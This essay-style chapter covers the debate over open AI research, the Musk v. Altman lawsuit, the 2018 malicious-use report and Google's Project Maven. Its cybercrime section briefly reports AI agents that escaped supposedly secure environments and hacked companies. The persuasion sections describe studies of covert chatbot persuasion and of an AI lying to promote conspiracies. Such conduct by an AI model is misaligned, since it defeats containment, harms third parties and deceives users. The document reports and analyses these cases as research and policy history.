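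Finally, the plan works only if progress is slow enough for the others to catch up. If one AI went from mediocre to far beyond human ability in a few weeks, its owner would be too far ahead for anyone else's AI to act as a check. This was one of the main points in the best-known early criticism of OpenAI's plan.

### Alexander's objection

In *Should AI Be Open?*, a reply published six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) imagined a group of elites in the 1920s who foresee nuclear weapons and fear that whichever country controls the uranium will rule the world. They find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Ford Model T, but a small mistake in building it blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household, satisfied that nobody can now monopolise the bomb, and a week later everyone is dead.

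Alexander argued that the founders were worrying about the wrong person, because openness would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of AI development. He replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes what she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the AI on while she is still testing.

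This depends on two assumptions, which Alexander stated openly. One is a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability in about a month. The other is that a very capable AI will be hard to control, so it matters little who owns it. He granted that OpenAI's model makes most sense if AI improves gradually and does what people ask.

But Alexander didn't think openness was needed in that case either. Competitors had overtaken Microsoft despite fears that it would use Windows to dominate everything, and the government could break up a company that did become too powerful. The remaining possibility was an AI that improved fast enough to overpower a government and still obeyed its owner. Dr. Evil would then be a real danger, and OpenAI shouldn't give him its research. So on Alexander's account, openness is always either unnecessary or dangerous.

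I find the part about slow progress the least convincing.

Alexander relied on the government to restrain a company that gained too much power, but a government may want that power for itself. Windows was also a poor comparison, because nobody could use it to pick targets or watch a whole population.

His hard takeoff has not happened in the eleven years since, but OpenAI's leaders now expect a change that could greatly speed up progress. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. It would be hard to hold that view and also count on everyone else having plenty of time to catch up.

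### Sutskever's answer

On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the email to the other founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

He accepted that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes things easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware. He proposed becoming less open as AI got closer. The "Open" in OpenAI, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

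This is a sensible reply to Alexander, who had hoped that OpenAI had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. But it seriously weakens the answer Altman gave Levy. Many AIs can restrain a bad one only if many people have strong AIs when AI is dangerous, and that is when Sutskever proposed to stop sharing. People would still get benefits such as cheaper medicine, but those wouldn't help them contain someone using AI maliciously.

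The remark about recruitment points to a second motive for openness, though it doesn't prove that the founders were insincere. OpenAI was then offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was making $800,000 a year at Facebook. Bostrom noted that talented young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, which gives any laboratory a reason other than altruism to be open.

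The founders also shared some of their reservations outside OpenAI. In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman's draft reply said that doing so was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. It added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Asked about the many-AIs argument, he wrote that agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", but that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk approved both replies, which were much more cautious than what Altman had told Levy three months earlier.

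### Bostrom on being open now and closed later

Bostrom considered almost exactly the policy that Sutskever had described in private, and he saw some merit in it. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will probably have spread anyway by the time it matters, so early openness adds little risk. A laboratory could benefit from openness now and stop sharing its work before the final stage.

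A policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share if the laboratory can reverse it whenever it likes. Openness appealed mainly because it might stop one group from keeping the benefits of AI for itself, but under such a policy outsiders must again trust the laboratory's intentions.

Staying open to the end has its own drawback, because it makes the race between developers closer. Bostrom gave the example of a developer who needs six more months to make a finished AI controllable. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but if a dozen rivals have the same code, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the safeguards. He also doubted that the resulting AIs would keep one another in check, because laboratories that build on the same published code might all copy the same flaw, and their systems would then fail together.

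Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He thought laboratories should share their safety methods and be open about their goals, and that outside experts might spot dangers that insiders had talked themselves out of seeing. One option was to publish only harmless research, and Bostrom pointed out that nobody was asking for the code of autonomous weapons to be public. But most basic AI research is dual use, so laboratories often can't separate the harmless part from the rest.

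Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that papers are safer to share than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She also warned that outsiders can't easily verify how much a company is sharing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness for open-weight models, based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks.

### From sharing research to sharing benefits

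OpenAI's public promises gradually moved towards what Sutskever had written. On an undated "About" page, from when it had 60 staff (probably the second half of 2017), OpenAI promised to distribute the *benefits* of AGI as widely and evenly as possible, whereas in 2015 it had wanted to distribute AI itself. OpenAI also said it would not keep information private for private gain, but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

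OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which set out its principles, completed the change. Under the first principle, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also says that it publishes most of its research, but expects to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. In 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

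The Charter also contains a different theory of safety. OpenAI says that it must be at the cutting edge, and that it fears a race in which nobody has time for precautions. If a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help. "Close" would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would leave fewer independent projects at the front, whereas Altman, in his answer to Levy, called for as many AIs as possible. The promise is much closer to what Alexander wanted for Dr. Good. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

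A company can share the benefits of AI while hosting the model itself. Hosting helps it prevent criminal use, but also leaves it to decide who can use the model. OpenAI's Charter has no rule about military customers, and its readers could disagree over whether a weapons contract harms humanity or protects a democracy. OpenAI dealt with these customers in a separate usage policy, which it later loosened.

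OpenAI has filed nine annual tax forms as a non-profit and changed its mission statement six times, according to Fortune (2026), and the 2025 form no longer mentions safety. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and it still mentions safety when it describes its mission online.

Altman still makes the founding argument. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that he wants to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He and Jakub Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The Decoder noted that Altman doesn't offer competing providers as an alternative. Even if a billion people rented AI from one company on equal terms, the company would have more power than any of them because it could change or withdraw the AI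 they all depend on.

The new version is better in one respect, because Altman no longer assumes, as he did in 2015, that the good majority will provide the defence. He writes that capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also wants people to use AI quickly to secure critical infrastructure, and can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

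### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm inside the non-profit, because it had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and enriching themselves.

According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk wanted the courts to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He also wanted Altman off the board. To win, he had to show that the founders' messages to him had created a formal charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had violated it.

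OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reported, and that Musk knew this. The emails give this defence some support. Musk questioned the non-profit structure before the launch, and by OpenAI's account he agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit and demanded a majority stake and full control. On openness his position was weaker still. OpenAI had already argued in March 2024 that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted his "Yup" as proof that he understood. (The quotation from Sutskever in that post's main text stops just before the part about recruitment.)

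The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft, an early investor. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and vowed to appeal, the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

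He is right that the court never decided what the founders had promised. But a victory would not have settled much about misuse, because the case was about who controls OpenAI and who profits from it. A restored non-profit could have kept its models just as closed, or sold them to the same armies.

DeepMind's sellers had legal standing to enforce their terms but little reason to do so, while Musk had plenty of reason but acted too late. State officials have had more success. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, won 20 concessions from OpenAI before they let it restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important to be a requirement that directors of the new corporation consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they make decisions about safety and security.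 The directors still have to judge whether a particular release or military contract serves that mission.

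## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI and its forecasts

In February 2018, 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on how people might use AI to do harm. It left open whether the good majority could contain an occasional bad actor, as Altman had assumed when he argued for spreading AI widely. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both later co-founded Anthropic. Most of the others came from universities and civil society. One was Joanna Bryson, who had called the military focus of DeepMind's ban a red herring.

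The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment, and conflicts that escalate uncontrollably because autonomous weapons react too fast.

### Six properties and three changes

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" starts from six properties of AI that matter for security. AI is dual use, and its software spreads quickly. It is often cheaper or faster than a person at a given task, and running more copies gets more done. It can exceed human ability. It also lets attackers stay anonymous and far from their victims, which may make them more willing to attack. Finally, AI systems have peculiar weaknesses. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make a system misread it,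 even though any driver would still recognise the sign.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted three changes from these properties. The first was that existing threats would grow, and the main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim knows. This works better than ordinary spam, but the fraudster has to research each victim. If AI does the research and the writing, more people can commit the fraud, each of them can do it more often, and they can target people who previously weren't worth the effort.

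*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted new threats. Most people can't convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm by hand, but AI might do both. Defenders who adopt AI also give attackers a new target. For example, if many robots run the same software, one trick could make all of them fail at once.

The third predicted change was in the character of a typical attack. Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would ease this trade-off, making attacks more effective and more finely targeted. It also predicted that attacks would be harder to trace and would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems more often.

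The forecasts applied only if nobody developed adequate defences, so they are hard to refute. If an attack never became common, the reason could be that defenders had acted on the report's warnings.

### Digital, physical and political attacks

The report sorts attacks into three domains. Digital attacks target computer systems. Physical attacks use drones, robots or vehicles to hurt people or damage infrastructure. Political attacks use surveillance, persuasion or deception against a society.

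Short invented stories illustrate each domain. In one, criminals use a security administrator's online profile to choose an advertisement she will fall for, which lets them steal her password. In another, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same brand that a ministry uses. In a third, the police detain a man who is planning a protest, because a prediction program has flagged him as a threat. The wrongdoer in that story is a government, and its police may well be acting legally.

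*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* identified no publicly documented attack that used AI. It cited demonstrations by "white hat" researchers, who look for security holes so that others can close them, and a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

### What the authors recommended

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

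1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
2. AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of the problem, such as the computer security practice of having a friendly team attack your own systems.
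4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

It would be hard to disagree with any of these recommendations, or to tell whether someone had followed them. The report's questions for further research were more specific. One was whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 a year later. Another was whether hosted models, which the report called "central access", could make AI widely available while limiting misuse. The report also warned companies against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors.

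A report on the misuse of AI could frighten the public or give attackers ideas. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered the first danger, noting that researchers were reluctant to discuss misuse because it might tarnish the field, reduce its funding or bring premature regulation. But the report warned that if researchers kept quiet, policymakers who didn't understand the technology might write bad rules. It asked policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits justified it, and argued that preventing misuse would also prevent delays to useful applications. It also said that disagreement among experts "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today".

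*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* answers the worry about instructing attackers less directly. Much of its technical evidence was already public, and its stories contain no working instructions. Reading that a robot can carry a bomb probably teaches an assassin little, but it might alert a ministry that had never thought about its cleaning robots. Detailed research results are a harder case, and the report partly accepts the objection to publishing them. Computer security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before making it public, and the report suggests that AI researchers might do the same.

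### Whether attack or defence gains more

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* analyses at length whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and leaves the question open. AI makes defence cheaper as well as attack, and one company can protect many people at once, as Google does with its spam filter. Large technology companies have the data, the staff and a commercial reason to keep their users safe.

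*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave a worse outlook for physical defence. A drone can strike almost anywhere, but radar, nets and lasers are expensive, so they would protect airports and military bases but not crowded streets. It also forecast that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking, and that any balance between attackers and defenders would probably be short-lived.

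On this account, Altman's good majority would not be equally safe. Governments and big corporations would protect themselves first, while small businesses, poorer countries and individuals would depend on whatever large technology companies chose to build into their products. The most promising defence in the 2018 report was to rely on companies like Google, although OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop Google from dominating AI.

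### AI in cybercrime since 2018

Criminals now use AI in digital attacks, as the 2018 report predicted. A 2026 survey by Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers use it, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. Developers have also recorded cases, including an espionage campaign that used Claude. But the survey could not establish whether attacks had become more numerous or severe overall, because it is hard to prove that AI caused a change. The 2018 report had faced the same difficulty, since investigators often can't tell whether a person or a program carried out an attack.

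Similarly, Bengio and colleagues consider individual cases of AI-assisted scams and blackmail well established, but data on how common they are remains limited. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that criminals increasingly use deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio of real people, for fraud. So the harm in the digital domain is real, but nobody has measured how much of it AI has added.

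One of the survey's judgements was soon outdated. In February, it said that AI was mostly helping attackers to prepare (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*) and could not "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (TechInformed, *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. This was not malicious use, because no criminal was directing the agents, but a criminal with agents that capable would need far less skill.

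### Drones and novices

The forecast about physical attacks is harder to assess. Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones by 2018, though people piloted them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that autonomy would let small groups do much more damage. Self-directed drones have since appeared in a few conflicts, but these cases don't settle whether the forecast was right, because they involved armed forces at war rather than the lone attackers the forecast was about.

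Researchers have used biology, which the 2018 report did not include in its physical domain, to test a more general claim in the report that AI lets unskilled people do what once took an expert. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had to teach themselves five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

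Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

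Participants used models that are now old: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result. A bigger problem was that the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and Hong and colleagues report that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer such errors. Newer general models have also come out, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

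In 2025, several AI companies released models with stronger safeguards because, as AAP reported, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The trial of mid-2025 models did not find this harm, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues also put one of the 2018 proposals into practice. Before they published, a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of doing so.

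### Persuasion in experiments

The 2018 report described hypothetical automated campaigns that would send each voter in a swing district a personal message. There is now much better evidence on whether AI can change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

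| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics themselves and had eight paid hours to prepare. Forty-three of them came back after coaching that included practice against the AI, and they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

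AI seems to win mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. The 2018 report emphasised a different mechanism, finding the right message for each person.

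In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by just under 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This fading matters less to a campaign that can reach people in the last week before an election.

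*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) supports the main result. In its two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these participants had agreed to take part in, or at least sit through, a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a service much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone),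 but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other users kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

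The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to help bring it up. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 among people who did get the message, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

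A determined company could do more than this. Velez and colleagues kept their instructions restrained and did not train the models specifically to persuade. But they chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which should have made persuasion easier. A newer model would probably argue better, but it would still have an opening only when the user mentioned money or work.

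The experiment also covers only one way to reach voters, a company biasing its own chatbot. A propagandist who messages strangers can raise any subject but has to get them to reply. Bengio and colleagues describe AI use in influence operations as documented but not yet widespread. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. That is a fair challenge to the 2018 forecast, but a successful covert campaign might leave little evidence.

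Experimenters have found that AI's power to persuade is very large, but harm to actual elections remains only a possibility. The 2018 report expressed the most concern about authoritarian states, where a government can combine propaganda with surveillance and censorship. We can't learn much about that from experiments on British and American volunteers.

Deception may be a bigger danger than honest argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI raised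 belief as readily as it lowered it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

A later correction reversed the effect, and instructing the models to say only accurate things greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But a propagandist running an open-weights model would write his own instructions.

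## Project Maven and Google's AI Principles, 2017 to 2026

The 2018 report on malicious use was mostly about criminals and propagandists. When it came out, Google's employees were arguing about the company's work for a lawful customer, the Pentagon. They had learned from an internal mailing list that Google was helping it analyse drone video for a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of them protested, Google gave up the contract, and in June 2018 it published AI Principles that ruled out work on weapons. Google removed that exclusion in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Maven continued without Google and grew into the system that helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in Iran.

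### Finding objects in drone video

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's first task was to automatically detect vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the article by Conger and Cameron that made Google's role public. Maven also let the military track individuals as they came to and left different places. The Pentagon was reportedly using it against Islamic State by December 2017.

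Maven's software was a real version of the hypothetical image recogniser that counts cattle or finds lost hikers. Engineers trained it on footage that people had labelled, and it marked objects in new footage for an analyst to review. Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* that Drew Cukor, the Marine Corps colonel who ran the project, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

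In Harvard's *Project Maven*, a former US Army officer describes picking targets from drone footage. The drone sends plain video to a command centre, where trained analysts decide whether they are looking at a friend or an enemy. From five kilometres away, a goatherd with a staff can look like a militant with a rifle. When the analysts think they have found a target, they send it up through several layers of approval, where others consider the law, the likely harm to civilians and the chance of success. This can take 24 to 36 hours. Maven automated part of the first step, in which analysts examine the video.

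### "Non-offensive uses only"

A Google spokesperson said the company was only providing open-source TensorFlow software to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

The point about open-source software is partly right. Google had offered TensorFlow, its software for building and training models, for free since 2015. The Pentagon could have downloaded it without asking, and Google had no way to take it back.

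But someone has to train a model with TensorFlow before it can recognise a truck, and the Pentagon was short of people who could do that. Greg Allen, co-author of a long report on military AI, wrote that before Maven the department didn't know how to buy AI properly or put it to use. Cukor told an industry audience that no finished product existed and that the only way to build one was "with commercial partners alongside us". So Google could still withhold its engineers' time. The engineers seem to have done more than hand over free software, because one of them, Reza Ghanadan, reported on the results. He wrote that in several cases the model had detected, with more than 90% confidence, a vehicle that expert labellers had missed.

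The restriction to unclassified data did little to limit how the Pentagon could use the trained model, because a model that has learned to recognise trucks in unclassified video will also recognise them in classified video.

The claim that the work was "non-offensive" is the hardest part of the defence to accept. The software marks a truck in the same way whether an analyst wants to keep a patrol away from an ambush or start the approval process for a strike. Analysis becomes targeting when somebody in the command centre decides to act on the mark, and Google had no part in that decision. Cukor had already said in July 2017 that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which is hard to reconcile with a purely non-offensive purpose.

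A 2019 case in Syria shows how directly a Maven detection can lead to an attack. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, bases this account on Katrina Manson's book about the project and earlier interviews by the American broadcaster NPR. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

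Palantir, a data-analysis company, had replaced Google by then, and it is unclear whether any of Google's work remained in the software. But the attack met the condition in Google's defence, because a person decided what to do about the flagged vehicle. The software had also spotted a vehicle that people had overlooked, which was the strength Ghanadan had described. It could detect a vehicle on the road but could not identify who was in it.

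### Four thousand signatures

Google had previously kept its distance from defence work. After buying several robotics companies, it pulled one of them out of a Pentagon competition. It also cut some defence contracts at Skybox, a satellite company it had acquired, and later sold the business, according to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*. These decisions and the promises to DeepMind's founders gave employees some reason to think they hadn't joined a defence contractor.

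Meanwhile, Eric Schmidt, who had just stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company, was chairing a Pentagon advisory board whose members advised on Maven. He had said the previous autumn that people in technology worried about the military "using their stuff to kill people incorrectly". Many of the protesters would have objected to the military using their work to kill people at all.

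About 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", The Quint reported. Some also resigned. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens left in May, while the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* later put the number at "several". Google decided not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

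Google gave up little with this concession. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and losing the goodwill of thousands of engineers would have hurt the company far more.

### What the principles ruled out

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They were not theoretical, he wrote, but "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". After seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

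1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury.
3. Surveillance tools that break internationally accepted norms.
4. AI with a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

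Under the rule on overall harm, Google itself weighed a product's benefits against its harms. Hassabis appealed to much the same test when he denied in 2025 that he had compromised. But the exclusion of weapons applied regardless of a product's benefits.

Whether a technology counted as a weapon depended largely on the words "principal purpose". Kelleher complained at the time that it was unclear which weapons they covered. They clearly cover missile guidance software, but they are much harder to apply to a general AI tool, which has no principal purpose until a customer gives it one. An army might use the same model for payroll, translation and picking targets, and if most of the work was payroll, Google could truthfully say that injury was not the main use. The word "implementation" helps a little because it refers to how someone actually uses the technology, but "principal" seems to apply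 to that as well. "Directly" also leaves room to argue that software which only advises a person is one step removed from the injury.

Google also promised to consider several factors when judging likely uses, including whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions" and whether the technology was unique or generally available. Google didn't say how much these factors would count, but the natural reading is that it felt more responsible for technology it had built to order than for technology anyone could get.

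This is partly reasonable, because a company can't supervise everyone who downloads free software, but it does know what it is building when a customer orders a targeting program. Google promised only to "work to limit" harmful applications, a softer wording than in its earlier guidelines, and reportedly explained that it could not control all uses of its technology. But the dual-use tools that armies can adapt to the most purposes then get the lightest scrutiny. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, asked what a developer's "ongoing responsibility" was after releasing such a product (Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018)), and the principles contained no real answer.

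Pichai also said that Google would keep working with armed forces in cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Most of this work is uncontroversial, though search and rescue can rely on the same kind of image recognition as Maven.

### Whether they would have barred Maven

Google's AI Principles probably would not have barred Maven. By Google's account, the software sorted video for people to review, so its principal purpose was analysis and the exclusion of weapons did not apply. Cukor's remark about weapon systems makes a better case for a ban, since helping a weapon detect its target comes close to directly facilitating injury. The wording could have been used to justify either refusing or accepting Maven.

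The other exclusions would have restricted Maven even less. Maven could track individuals, but no internationally accepted norm clearly forbids an army from watching the territory it is fighting over. The campaign against Islamic State was not in itself contrary to human rights. Google could also have argued that the benefits outweighed the harm, because better recognition might spare civilians. TensorFlow was general-purpose and freely available, which also favoured the contract, although training models for the Pentagon's 38 categories looks more like custom work.

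The petition asked Google never to build "warfare technology", which would clearly have barred Maven. Pichai promised not to build weapons, a narrower commitment that leaves out most military AI. Google left Maven because of staff pressure, and later managers who faced less pressure could have signed a similar contract without changing the principles.

### The exclusions disappear

Google went back to the Pentagon while the exclusions were in force. In December 2022 it won a share of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* kept the four exclusions but added that "this list may evolve".

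On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four promises. In a blog post that day, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that shared values such as freedom and human rights should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when reporters asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred them to this post, which didn't mention the promises.

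Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai two weeks later. They asked why Google had dropped the limits, whether it was now developing anything that could be considered a weapon, and, if so, how it planned to reduce the risks. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) also quotes the new principles, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and says it will align its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The revision thus kept international law as a goal but no longer as a limit. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected to Google's "imprecise commitments".

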